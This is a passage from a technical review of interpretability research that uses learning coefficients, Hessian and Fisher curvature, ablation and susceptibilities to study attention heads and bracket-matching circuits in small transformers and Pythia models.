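- They calculated *composition scores*, which compare the directions to which an earlier head writes with those from which a later head reads. During the fourth stage, the scores between multigram heads in the two layers rose together, while those between first-layer multigram heads and induction heads began to fall.

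Wang and colleagues call the result the *multigram circuit*. The path-patching test covers the connection to one bracket head, so the evidence for the rest of the circuit comes mainly from the composition scores.

The refined coefficients suggested where to look for a previously undescribed relation between heads, but the clue came from comparing many heads over time on two carefully chosen measures. No coefficient showed which second-layer head was being helped, or that the help involved nested brackets. The result also does not require λ itself to measure organization. If a head stops storing simple phrases, fewer of its weight directions affect predictions of those phrases, and the effective dimension on that measure falls.

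### Other training runs and the order of the estimates

Wang and colleagues trained three more models from different random starting weights. Two of them developed one induction head and one previous-token head instead of two of each. In some runs, the whole model's LLC had no stage in which it fell, although Hoogland and colleagues had found the same first four stages in all five of their runs. The coefficients of the multigram heads still began to decline after the second stage in every run. This is a good reason to track components separately, since the same change in the heads can occur with or without a visible fall in the whole model's LLC.

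The clusters from the first run also sorted most heads in the other runs correctly. In the first layer, however, one clustering placed a previous-token head with the current-token heads, and in another run the current-token head did not stand out. For these runs, Wang and colleagues report the curves and clusters, but not the pattern counts or the tests of the multigram circuit. The link between the curves and the types of head therefore has better support than the link between final values and memorized patterns.

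All these results depend on the order of the estimates, which Wang and colleagues trust more than the values. Nobody can check this order directly in a transformer, but *From Global to Local* tests the order of estimates in deep linear networks by counting how often pairs of estimates have the same order as the exact values. Two samplers that adapt their steps to each weight preserved the order more often, and over a wider range of step sizes, than the plain sampler Wang and colleagues used.

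The plain sampler's estimates were also consistently too low at the most degenerate solutions but accurate at more typical ones. If the same is true for heads, the sampler could rank two heads with nearly equal coefficients but different kinds of degeneracy in the wrong order.

*From Global to Local* also reports estimates for attention heads in a four-layer transformer without feedforward layers. One of the adaptive samplers, which scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, gave similar curves at different step sizes and failed visibly when the steps were too large. The plain sampler's curves depended more on the step size, and its wrong estimates could look plausible. The two-layer results are unlikely to be merely noise, because the curves agree with the head types, but a sampling error that differs by head type could still affect them. Repeating the study of sixteen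 heads with the adaptive sampler would test for such an error.

### Heads in a billion-weight model

The largest comparison of component coefficients with a known circuit uses Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 feedforward layers. Ji and colleagues gave it strings of nested brackets and used ablation and related methods to find the components it uses to predict the next closing bracket. They found a circuit of 26 components in five stages. The five stages encode each token, record the open brackets, read off the required type, select the matching closing bracket, and adjust the final prediction.

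To check the second stage, they removed the record of open brackets from the outputs of the components that write it. Accuracy fell from 61% to 15%, while removing random information of the same size hardly changed accuracy. This established the circuit without using the learning coefficient.

They then estimated each component's coefficient with a sampler that changed the weights by about a tenth of their typical size. On the bracket strings, the rank correlation between this estimate and the effect of ablating the component was 0.64 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). It was 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the feedforward layers. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16 overall and −0.18 among the heads. However, the natural text contained only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and Ji and colleagues had not identified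 a circuit for the natural text.

The order of the estimates, including which components ranked highest, also depended on how the sampler scaled its random changes to the weights. When Ji and colleagues gave every weight changes of the same absolute size, instead of changes in proportion to the typical size of the weights around it, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. This also altered the overall size of the changes. An exact coefficient would not depend on these choices, but the estimates did, so trusting their order requires at least a fixed sampling scheme.

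At the settings used for these correlations, the estimate mostly reflects total curvature. Ji and colleagues also tracked a version that comes closer to counting directions throughout training. Among the 118 components outside the circuit, changes in this version correlated at 0.47 with changes in the effect of ablation, after adjusting for general trends such as the model's loss. Among the 26 circuit components, the correlation was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues conclude that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by having a stronger effect along directions that already mattered. A mechanism can therefore become much more important to the network without a matching rise in its coefficient.

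The eight heads in the model's first layer provide a test of whether refined coefficients can reveal a relation between components. Ablating them together does far more damage than the sum of the eight separate effects, so the heads partly compensate for one another. Their joint coefficient was 3.90, about 6% less than the sum of their separate coefficients, 4.14. This suggests that the heads share a few weight directions, as x and y do in the loss (x + y)².

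A joint coefficient lower than the sum of the separate ones does not show that attention heads back each other up. In the loss x²y², which describes a perfect backup, the joint coefficient is higher than that sum. When the loss is quadratic near the trained weights, the joint estimate cannot exceed the sum. The sampler makes small moves that stay in this nearly quadratic region, whereas ablation removes a head completely and shows whether the others can replace it.

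## Curvature, Fisher information and ablation as rival measurements

The learning coefficient is hard to estimate. Researchers can compare the parts of a network more simply by measuring how sharply the loss curves, or by ablating a component and measuring how much the loss rises. If these methods distinguish mechanisms equally well, the match between coefficients and types of attention head is weaker evidence that the coefficient is especially sensitive to structure.

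### Trace, rank, Fisher information and ablation

The *Hessian trace* measures total curvature, so a few steep directions can dominate it. The *Hessian rank* only counts the curved directions, and half the rank is a lower bound on λ. Wang and colleagues give a short argument for this bound. Near a minimum, the loss can be written, in suitable coordinates, as a quadratic function of r variables, where r is the rank, plus a function of the remaining variables. The learning coefficients of the two parts add, so λ is r/2 plus the coefficient of the second part. For the loss x²y² at the origin, the rank is zero and all of λ comes from the second part.

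*Fisher information* measures how strongly small changes to the weights affect the model's predictions. The KL divergence measures how far the new predicted distribution is from the original one, and the Fisher matrix is the Hessian of this divergence. Because the new predictions are compared with the trained model's own predictions rather than the right answers, the trained weights are always an exact minimum.

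An *ablation score* is the rise in loss when a component's output is replaced. It can be large or small whatever the value of λ. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts s times a single weight, where the weight's trained value is 1. λ is ½ for every nonzero s, but setting the weight to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which is 0.005 when s is 0.1 and 50 when s is 10.

The next table compares curvature measures for three invented components, each with a quadratic loss. The estimated LLC is the value that perfect sampling would give at the settings Wang and colleagues used for attention heads.

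| Directions that affect the loss | Trace | λ (half the rank) | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 direction of curvature 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 directions of curvature 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 directions of curvature 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 65 |

The trace cannot distinguish these components. The estimated LLC ranks them correctly, but it is much too low for the third, whose curvatures are below the sampler's soft threshold of about 6.7.

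For a quadratic loss, the estimate is a soft version of half the rank. Ji and colleagues point out that it equals half of the effective number of well-determined parameters, a quantity David MacKay used in 1992. *Flatness After All?* (2025) also recommends a soft rank of the Hessian, instead of the trace, for assessing how well a network will generalize. Neither MacKay's quantity nor the soft rank requires singular learning theory, which adds something new only where the loss is not quadratic.

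### The two-layer language model

Wang and colleagues estimated the Hessian trace of their two-layer model throughout training, using the curvature along 50 random directions. The whole-model trace showed the boundaries between stages LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4. It did not separate LM2 from LM3, where the LLC began to fall. After LM4 the trace kept rising, while the LLC nearly leveled off.

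Greater steepness could explain the late rise, as it could in the quadratic networks after grokking. The largest curvature in the language model peaked at about 5,000. If one direction's curvature rises from 2,500 to 5,000, the trace grows by 2,500 but the estimated LLC grows by less than 0.001.

The traces of individual heads partly separated the head types. In the first layer, the previous-token heads had long plateaus, most of the multigram heads peaked at about the same time, and the current-token head differed from the rest in scale. In the second layer, one induction head peaked later than the rest, but the other induction head looked like a multigram head. Many of the curves were unstable, which made their turning points hard to locate. On computer code, the traces were too noisy to interpret. Wang and colleagues suspect a problem with their method, because some earlier runs that used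 less computation were less noisy.

The trace of the Fisher matrix, estimated only for the whole model, followed much the same curve over training as the Hessian trace. It was noisier because each estimate requires new text generated by the model at that point in training.

The Hessian rank should be the closest rival to λ, but the estimates were inconclusive. In practice, almost no curvature is exactly zero, so Wang and colleagues counted the directions with curvature above a threshold. With a fixed threshold of 500, the count barely changed early in training. With a threshold that moved during training, set at 7% of the largest curvature, the count had no clear interpretation. Neither count revealed the stage boundaries that were consistent across other methods.

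The fixed threshold was about 75 times as high as the LLC sampler's soft threshold, so the rank estimate left out most of the range of curvature that affects the LLC. A much lower threshold was not practical because the method approximates a sharp cutoff with a polynomial, and the one used cannot resolve differences in curvature much smaller than about 100 over this model's range. The poor result is therefore little evidence against the rank itself.

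Wang and colleagues also ablated each head in three ways, by replacing its output with zero, with its average, or with its output for a different text. The ablation scores rose during LM4 for the previous-token heads and for one induction head. The other induction head stood out less clearly than it did in the LLC curves. The ablation scores better showed the unusual history of the multigram head that at first attended to spaces, while the LLC better showed that this head ended up as an ordinary multigram head.

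Their overall assessment of the methods is as follows.

| Measurement | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Refined LLC | clear turning points; reflects the loss beyond second order; best theoretical support | needs careful tuning; true values unknown in transformers |
| Hessian trace | widely used; easy to tune | unstable; limited to second order; less theoretical support |
| Fisher trace | curvature is never negative; basis in information theory | noisier than the Hessian trace |
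| Hessian rank | gives a lower bound on λ | slow to compute; depends heavily on the threshold |
| Ablation | usually cheaper | many possible replacements and little theory for choosing one |

This comparison favors the refined LLC for tracking heads through training. The advantage is hard to quantify because Wang and colleagues compared the curves by eye and reported clustering only for the LLC. Part of the advantage may come from noise in the other estimates.

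The advantage largely disappears at the end of training. Ranking the heads by the third kind of ablation gave an order very close to the one from refined LLC, and ranking them by Hessian trace gave a similar order. So memorizing heads rank above heads with simple rules for reasons that aren't specific to the learning coefficient. But the agreement makes sampling error a less likely explanation for that ranking, because the trace and the LLC estimate are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The trace uses second derivatives at a single point, whereas the LLC estimate uses the loss and its gradient at many nearby points.

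### Calibrating the sampler in a billion-weight model

According to Ji and colleagues' November 2026 paper, no earlier work on large language models had compared the learning coefficient with an independently identified mechanism, set a limit on how far the sampler may move the weights, or separated the estimate from Fisher information. Urdshals and colleagues had used an adaptive sampler, the kind that did best in *From Global to Local*, but that benchmark uses linear networks with at most about 100 million weights. For generic weight settings, it has exact coefficients only up to about 10,000 weights, because larger calculations are infeasible.

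Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B at 154 points in its training. They chose the task of closing nested brackets because its exact solution is known. A program can keep a list of the open brackets and remove the last one whenever it closes. The last bracket on the list always determines which closing bracket must come next. This gives precise targets for testing whether the network represents the list.

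The circuit of 26 components they found by intervention accounts for most of the behavior. When they restricted the outputs of 24 components to directions that represent the current token, the open brackets, the position and the answer, the model kept 76% of its average preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. The model's final accuracy of about 60% understates what it had learned, because 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

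They then ran the usual sampler on the whole model and on five of its components. The table gives the median movement of the weights, relative to their typical size, and the whole model's loss on closing brackets, which was 1.38 before sampling.

| Sampler settings | Movement of the weights | Loss under sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, smaller steps | 3.0 times their size | 0.81 |
| Standard, larger steps | 6.9 times their size | 3.42 |
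| Very weak pull toward low loss and toward the trained weights | 4.8 times their size | 10.56 |
| Very strong localization | 0.08 times their size | 1.41 |

None of the first three settings measured the neighborhood of the trained weights. With smaller steps, the sampler in effect trained the model further on the bracket strings, so the loss fell and most estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient. With very weak localization, the loss was close to 10.8, the loss from guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens. Very strong localization kept the weights in place but left the loss almost no influence on the samples.

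Ji and colleagues therefore defined an acceptable region in advance. Within it, the average KL divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02, the loss changes by at most 0.1, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size. They drew random changes to one component at a time, discarded those that left the region, and counted the rest more heavily if their loss was lower. Every draw stayed inside the region in 88.5% of the cases tested when the changes were a tenth of the weights' typical size, and in nearly all cases when they were a fortieth.

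### What remains after accounting for Fisher information

Fisher information describes the loss only to second order, so it can serve as a control. If the coefficient reflects structure that curvature does not capture, its estimate should differ from the value calculated from the Fisher matrix, and the difference should depend on each component's role in the circuit. If the coefficient measures only effective dimension, the Fisher matrix should reproduce most of the estimate, and any remaining difference should have no particular connection to the circuit.

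The results match the second prediction. At the end of training, the estimated LLC and the Fisher trace ranked the 144 components in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.997 on the bracket strings and 0.999 on brackets in natural text. The Fisher trace would therefore have almost the same correlation with ablation as the 0.64 reported for the estimated LLC in the previous section.

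At these settings, the estimate did not count dimensions either. In a test with 18 components, doubling the inverse temperature multiplied the typical estimate by 1.95, and doubling the size of the random changes multiplied it by 3.86, while a count of dimensions would hardly have changed. When every curvature is far below the sampler's soft threshold, the estimate is the trace multiplied by a constant.

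To get closer to a count, Ji and colleagues calculated the estimate from the full range of Fisher curvatures. This requires no sampling, so they could lower the threshold as far as they liked. Lowering it tenfold multiplied the count by about four near the middle of the range they examined and by about eight at the lowest thresholds. The count must eventually level off, because each component has a finite number of weights, but it had not started to do so within that range.

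This is also a problem for the effective-dimension reading, because if there is no gap between the directions that matter and those that do not, the number that matter depends on the chosen cutoff. An estimate is meaningful only together with the sampler settings that produced it, as with the quadratic networks in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*.

Ji and colleagues also measured how far the loss departs from a quadratic. They averaged the loss over opposite changes to the weights, which cancels the odd-order terms, and compared two sizes of change to isolate the fourth-order term. For small changes, this term typically made up about 0.03% of the estimate, and less than 0.33% in 90% of cases. It reached about 10% when the changes were 0.4 times the weights' typical size, but many of those changes left the acceptable region.

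The fourth-order term did not reflect the components' roles. It rose and fell at about the same times in nearly all components, with a typical rank correlation of 0.93 between any two. Over training, a component with a larger fourth-order term tended to have a slightly smaller ablation effect (correlation −0.24 after adjusting for the Fisher trace and general trends).

These measurements do not show that the exact λ equals half the Fisher rank. A direction in which the loss rises only as x⁴ adds ¼ to λ, but at this experiment's precision it would add almost nothing to the estimate. Pythia-1B could have many such directions, and they could be related to its mechanisms, but the experiment shows that current estimates would not detect them.

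One result favors the usual sampler, which moved the weights several times their size. Ji and colleagues trained a linear readout, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal values how far back the last unmatched opening bracket is. Over training, the sampler's estimates for the model's components followed the probe's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.46 after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. None of the local measures did so. But changes in the estimate and in the probe's accuracy from one checkpoint to the next were almost unrelated (0.02), so a slow trend that affects both could explain the correlation. The sampler also destroys the model's predictions, which means it is not measuring a local coefficient.

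### Importance and interaction

The Fisher trace and the effect of ablation tended to change together during training, with a typical correlation of 0.51 between adjacent checkpoints. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own ablation curve with the median curve of all the components, the correlation was still 0.50.

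A single direction predicted ablation much better than the total over millions of directions. The *gain Fisher* measures how much the predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down. Its changes correlated at 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect, and once Ji and colleagues adjusted for it, the Fisher trace added almost nothing (0.07). A close match is expected because scaling an output down slightly is a mild form of ablation. The result still shows that a component's importance depends mainly on one direction, which a total such as λ or the trace combines with all the others.

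The count of directions contained some information that the trace lacked. After adjusting for the trace, changes in the count correlated at 0.40 with changes in the component's own ablation effect, compared with 0.13 for the median curve. This supports the effective-dimension reading over one based on steepness alone. But the association nearly vanished among the circuit components (see the previous section), and the count came from the Fisher matrix without sampling.

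A component's curvature can also change while its own weights stay fixed, because it depends on the inputs the component receives and on how later components use its output. Ji and colleagues separated these influences by combining parts of the model from different checkpoints. Late in training the Fisher trace rose, and changes in earlier parts of the network typically accounted for the whole rise. Changes in the components' own weights would have lowered it slightly. Since the estimated LLC was nearly proportional to the trace at their sampler settings, a late rise in a component's LLC need not mean the component itself became more complex.

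Ablation has a weakness too, because its result depends on what replaces the original output. When Ji and colleagues set the outputs of all eight first-layer heads to zero, the model's preference for the correct bracket fell by 1.78, about half its original value. When they instead used each head's average output at that position, it fell by only 0.14. The learning coefficient and the Fisher information require no such choice, but they depend on the units used to measure changes to the weights.

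The same eight heads show how poorly the totals reflect relations between components. At step 32,000, ablating the heads together lowered the preference by 2.80, whereas their separate effects added up to only 0.08, so the heads were almost perfect substitutes for one another. By the end of training the figures were 1.56 and 1.33, so most of this redundancy had gone. Over the same period, the gap between the joint coefficient and the larger sum of the separate ones grew from about 2% to about 6% of that sum, although it should have shrunk if it measured this kind of redundancy.

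Ji and colleagues had more success with a measure designed for pairs. Their *interaction curvature* measures how changing one component alters the model's response to another, beyond the effects of either component alone. They compared it over training with the extra effect of ablating both components, after removing the part that a model without such interactions would also show. On three new sets of bracket strings, the correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 for 43 pairs from the circuit and about 0.05 for 43 control pairs. The association is weak, but it remained after they adjusted for each pair's Fisher information.

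They also constructed an example in which the learning coefficient misses such an interaction completely. Let a and b be the changes in the strengths of two components, and let the loss be

log cosh a + log cosh b + log cosh(κab)

where κ sets how strongly the components interact. Near the trained setting, a = b = 0, the loss is close to (a² + b²)/2 for every κ. λ is therefore 1, and the Fisher matrix is the same, whether or not the components interact. Removing both components, which means setting a and b to −1, raises the loss by log cosh κ more than the two separate removals combined. This excess is zero when κ = 0 and about 1.3 when κ = 2.

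## Two ways to classify brackets, and the move from one number to many

The loss with two interacting components is an invented example. To test whether the learning coefficient reflects the kind of mechanism a trained network uses, researchers need networks with the same architecture that fit the same data equally well by different methods. Training on a simple bracket task produces such networks.

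### Two rules that fit the same data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained small transformers to label strings of up to 40 round brackets as true or false. Two rules give the right label for every training string. The counting rule labels a string true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point as the string is read from left to right.

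| Example | Equal counts | Correctly nested | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | training, labeled true |
| `(()(((` | no | no | training, labeled false |
| `))((` | yes | no | held-out test |

The two rules differ only on the held-out strings. Li and colleagues treat "false" as the right answer for these strings, so a network that counts brackets scores near 0 and one that checks nesting scores near 1.

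Li and colleagues trained 270 networks with one to three layers, and all of them correctly labeled at least 99% of new strings like those in training. On the held-out strings, most networks clustered around one of the two rules. A few one-layer networks instead classified these strings by their first bracket, and no one-layer network learned nesting. Weight decay favored nesting in two-layer networks but counting in three-layer ones. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on settings like depth and weight decay. This is another reason to compare learning coefficients only within one architecture.

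Held-out accuracy shows which rule a network follows, but networks can follow the same rule through different mechanisms. Networks that followed the nesting rule often had attention heads that tracked positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Some of these heads always attended to those positions, while others attended either to them or to the remaining positions, depending on how the string ended. When Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, held-out accuracy fell in networks with the first kind of head but rose in networks with the second.

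### Susceptibilities

Wang and Murfet wanted to control which rule a network learns. When two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner favors the one with the lower learning coefficient, so they used susceptibilities to find training strings that would raise one solution's coefficient relative to the other's.

A susceptibility measures how the average of some quantity φ, taken over the sampler's random draws of the weights, responds when a small share h of the data shifts towards a particular example x. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define it and show that it equals a covariance:

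χ = (1/nβ) · dE[φ]/dh = −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L)

Here ℓₓ is the loss on the example, L is the average loss, and φ is usually the rise in L above its trained value. The covariance uses only draws made with the original data, so one set of draws gives the susceptibility to every example.

Consider a network with one weight w, whose trained value is 0. Ordinary examples have the loss ½w², and a second kind of example has a loss that depends more strongly on the weight, 5.5w². Let nβ and the localization strength γ both be 100. With ordinary examples alone, the average loss has curvature 1 and the draws of w have variance 1/200. If the second kind makes up 10% of the data, the curvature is 2 and the variance falls to 1/300.

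| Share of the second kind | Average rise in the original loss | Average rise in the loss on the current data | Estimated LLC | Exact LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.0017 | 0.0033 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The susceptibility to the second kind of example is negative, because the new data constrain the weight more and the original loss rises less. But the estimated LLC goes up, because the loss on the new data is steeper. The exact LLC does not change.

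Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the refined LLC. The example shows that this description is loose, because the susceptibility includes only the change in the draws, whereas the LLC estimate also changes because it uses a different loss. These two effects can have opposite signs.

### Adding strings that are hard for one rule

Wang and Murfet measured whole-model susceptibilities to 1,024 training strings in 30 of the original networks. For each string, they took the difference between the average over the three networks with the highest held-out accuracy (about 0.91) and the average over the three with the lowest (0.11 or less). Under simplifying assumptions, the best way to reweight the training data is in proportion to this difference.

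They examined the strings with the largest differences and found two recognizable types:

- *Almost nested* strings are correctly nested apart from two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. Their susceptibilities were higher in the nesting networks.
- *Almost equal* strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and the closing brackets are ahead for at least as much of the string as the opening ones, as in `))((((`. Their susceptibilities were higher in the counting networks.

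Some correctly nested strings also had large differences in favor of counting, but Wang and Murfet found them harder to interpret and left them out. The experiment therefore tested their description of the strings rather than the exact weights from the theory.

They generated many strings of each type and used them to replace part of the "false" half of the 200,000 training strings. This made almost nested strings roughly 70 times as common and almost equal strings about 20 times as common. Both rules still gave the right label for every training string.

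Wang and Murfet then estimated the LLCs of 15 of the original three-layer networks on each dataset, without changing the networks' weights. They also trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten random starting points and ten orders of the data.

| Dataset | LLC of existing counting networks | LLC of existing nesting networks | Mean held-out accuracy of new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
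| With almost nested strings | almost unchanged | much higher | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | lower | much lower | 0.497 |

As planned, the almost nested strings raised the LLC of the nesting networks, and all 100 new networks learned to count. Wang and Murfet chose the almost equal strings to raise the LLC of the counting networks. These strings did shift the new networks towards nesting, but they lowered the LLC of all the networks, most of all those that checked nesting.

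Wang and Murfet suggest that the theory failed here because it describes very small changes to the data, and theirs were large. Another possible reason, based on the one-weight example, is that a susceptibility does not determine whether the LLC will rise or fall, even when the change is small.

### What the bracket experiment shows about the coefficient

Wang and Murfet discuss how the LLC changes between datasets, but not which rule has the higher LLC on the original data. The difference in estimated LLC between the nesting and counting networks grew with one set of added strings and shrank with the other, so it can be zero on at most one of the three datasets. The estimated LLC can therefore distinguish networks that fit the same data by different rules, which is some of the best evidence that it responds to the kind of mechanism a network uses.

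But the same measurements show that the LLC depends on the data as well as the mechanism. The 15 networks had the same weights, and so the same mechanisms, on all three datasets, yet their LLCs changed. A rise in a network's LLC after a change of dataset therefore doesn't show that the network computes anything differently, and no particular value identifies the nesting rule.

The added strings may have changed the estimates without changing the exact coefficient. Ji and colleagues' argument about prose and code implies that making some inputs more or less common, within limits, leaves the exact coefficient of a perfect solution unchanged. Both types of added string already occur among the random strings that Li and colleagues used, so adding them only makes them more common. This probably changed how steeply the loss rises, which affects the estimate. At Wang and Murfet's settings (nβ =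 100 and γ = 500), a direction with a curvature of 5 gets half its full weight.

Steepness also affects Bayesian learning from finite data, through the constant c in the volume law. The intervention could therefore work as a Bayesian would expect even if the exponent λ stayed the same. Its success would then be evidence for the sampled quantity rather than for λ.

The Bayesian explanation has other gaps. It assumes that the two solutions have equal loss, but Li and colleagues report similar accuracy, not equal loss. With 200,000 examples, a loss difference of 0.001 outweighs a difference of 16 in λ. If the losses were equal, a difference of 1 in λ would make one rule about 200,000 times as probable as the other, but training on the original data gave a mixture of both. Ordinary training also need not follow the posterior.

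The bracket patterns in the strings may provide a simpler explanation. In an almost nested string, closing brackets outnumber opening ones only at the last two positions, so a network that relies on such violations has few to detect. In an almost equal string, violations are common, but the total numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by only two. Each set of strings may therefore make one of the two cues more useful during training. Wang and Murfet did not report adding strings with small susceptibility differences, a comparison that would have helped show whether the differences predict a string's effect.

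The result is still striking as a method of control. Wang and Murfet changed how networks classify strings outside the training data, using only training strings that both rules label identically. They found those training strings by examining the networks, and the retraining results matched their predicted direction in both cases.

### One entry for each attention head

The bracket experiment used one susceptibility per string for the whole model. Baker and colleagues instead compute one for each attention head, so each token in its context gets a vector with one number per head. They stack these vectors into a table with one row per token.

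Baker and colleagues borrow the idea from physics, where a material's internal structure is whatever causes the patterns in its responses to outside disturbances. They treat changes in the data as the disturbances to a network, and look for structure in the relations between the rows and columns of the table.

For each head, φ is the rise in loss when only that head's weights move. After the head's average is subtracted, a negative susceptibility roughly means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable, which suggests the head helps predict it. A positive susceptibility roughly means that such changes tend to make the token more probable, which suggests the head normally suppresses it.

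Baker and colleagues applied the method to the two-layer, sixteen-head language model from the earlier sections, using 20,000 tokens from each of various datasets. They analyzed each layer with *principal component analysis*, which finds the combination of columns that accounts for the most variation between rows, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

| Component | Share of variation, first layer | Share of variation, second layer | Main pattern |
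|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.3% | 99.1% | all heads respond alike; separates the beginnings of words from their endings |
| Second | 1.8% | 0.4% | separates the induction circuit from the other heads |
| Third | 0.7% | 0.1% | partly separates heads that match brackets |

The second component has one sign for the five heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the induction circuit (two induction heads, two previous-token heads and the current-token head) and the opposite sign for the other eleven. On the data side, it contrasts repeated sequences with word endings. According to the signs, the circuit promotes the repeated sequences and the other heads suppress them. Baker and colleagues found the same division in all four models they trained from different random weights.

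This is closer to organized structure than anything found with a single coefficient, because it groups heads by their role and links the group to a pattern in the text. But it does not show that the heads pass information to one another. Baker and colleagues analyzed the two layers separately and matched first-layer heads to second-layer heads by the kinds of token involved, without measuring a connection between them.

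The method also gives different information from ablation. For the two heads and two datasets that Baker and colleagues compared, a token's susceptibility was almost uncorrelated with the change in its loss after ablation. The refined LLC, in contrast, had ranked this model's heads in much the same order as ablation.

The second component's small size helps explain why a single number misses the circuit. The first component is nearly uniform across heads, and the second is at right angles to it, so the second component's entries sum to nearly zero. Adding a token's susceptibilities across the heads would therefore cancel almost all the information about the induction circuit.

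### Reweighting tokens to change a circuit

If the second component reflects the induction circuit, changing the loss weight of the tokens at its negative end during training should change the circuit. Wang and Murfet tested this by retraining the language model with four different loss weights for the most strongly negative tokens, training four models with each weight.

With a weight of zero, almost no induction heads formed. With a weight of two or four, they formed earlier and scored higher on a standard test of whether a head attends to earlier occurrences of the current sequence. The test uses attention patterns, so it measures the circuit independently of the susceptibilities. Models with the normal weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of four often had three.

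The susceptibilities changed as well. In one model trained with a weight of zero, the second component accounted for 1.0% of the variation, compared with 3.0% in a model with the normal weight. The intervention also changed some susceptibilities to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets, so it was not perfectly selective.

The experiment confirms that these tokens matter for the induction circuit. But many of them are repeated sequences, and a researcher who already knew what induction heads do could have chosen similar tokens with a text search. Wang and Murfet did not report a comparison with such a search. The advantage of susceptibilities would be clearer for a circuit whose function nobody knew beforehand. Computing the susceptibilities for this model also took about 500 times as much computation as training it once.

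### Clusters of tokens and sparse-autoencoder features

In a larger model, a few principal components are unlikely to separate all the patterns the network has learned. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups tokens with similar susceptibility vectors. It finds 510 clusters among 780,000 tokens in context, using Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights.

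Many clusters reflect what a token does, not just which token it is. For example, an asterisk used for multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks emphasized text. Conversely, one cluster contains various letters that serve as variable names after a multiplication sign. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with the features that sparse autoencoders find. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. The matching features were active on tokens from other clusters at rates mostly below 5%.

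The agreement is informative because sparse autoencoders analyze activations, while susceptibilities come from changes to the weights. But the features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, because no suitable autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues also caution against overinterpreting the rate, since several features can be active on one token but each token belongs to at most one cluster.

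The percentage is also hard to judge without knowing how many matches other groupings would produce. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, and many clusters consist of a single repeated token. A feature could match such a cluster by detecting that token. Grouping tokens by identity alone and counting the matches would provide a baseline.

Gordon and colleagues tested whether the shape of the loss matters. When they replaced the sampler's draws with random noise that ignored the loss, they found only 288 clusters, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. This shows that the susceptibilities contain information from the loss landscape, but not that they need anything beyond its curvature, because the noise had the same size in every direction. Noise matched to the Fisher information would be a stricter control, and Ji and colleagues found that Fisher information reproduced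 almost all of the refined LLC.

Clustering worked less well in larger models, where Gordon and colleagues found between 241 and 358 clusters. They suggest that sampling is harder in those models and that responses to many patterns may become difficult to tell apart.

### Does the change concede the point?

None of these researchers says the LLC has failed as a measure of structure, and Wang and Murfet still aim at whole-model coefficients in the bracket task. Their hypothesis about the posterior never required λ to capture all of the structure.

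In practice, though, the move from one number to many implies that one number is not enough to describe organized structure. Baker and colleagues define internal structure through the patterns in a whole table of responses, so a single coefficient cannot describe it.

Two models with the same λ show what the extra numbers add. The model from the first section that memorizes 1,000 unrelated entries, one in each weight, has λ = 500. Suppose a second model also has 1,000 weights and a quadratic loss, but every weight affects every example, and some examples depend on all the weights more strongly than others. Its λ is also 500.

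We can treat each weight as a component and compute its susceptibility to each example. In the first model, each weight responds distinctively to its own example and almost identically to all the rest, so the table of susceptibilities contains 1,000 separate patterns. In the second, all the weights respond together, so one pattern describes the whole table. The susceptibilities distinguish the unorganized model from the one whose weights act together, although λ does not.

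Measuring more numbers helps only if they distinguish the right things. Hitchcock and colleagues studied connected chains on a grid and found that the susceptibility of the whole loss mainly reflected how well the model was adjusted to the range of densities in its training data. They got the useful prediction by restricting the measurement to the sites that had to be occupied, which required knowing in advance what the task was about.

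*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises the further objection that susceptibilities are averages over weights sampled near one trained network, so they do not show whether the network would respond the same way each time if training continued. The retraining experiments answer part of this objection by showing that changes to the data shift which rule or circuit forms across many new networks. But these experiments start from the beginning of training, so they do not test how a network that has already formed a mechanism would respond.
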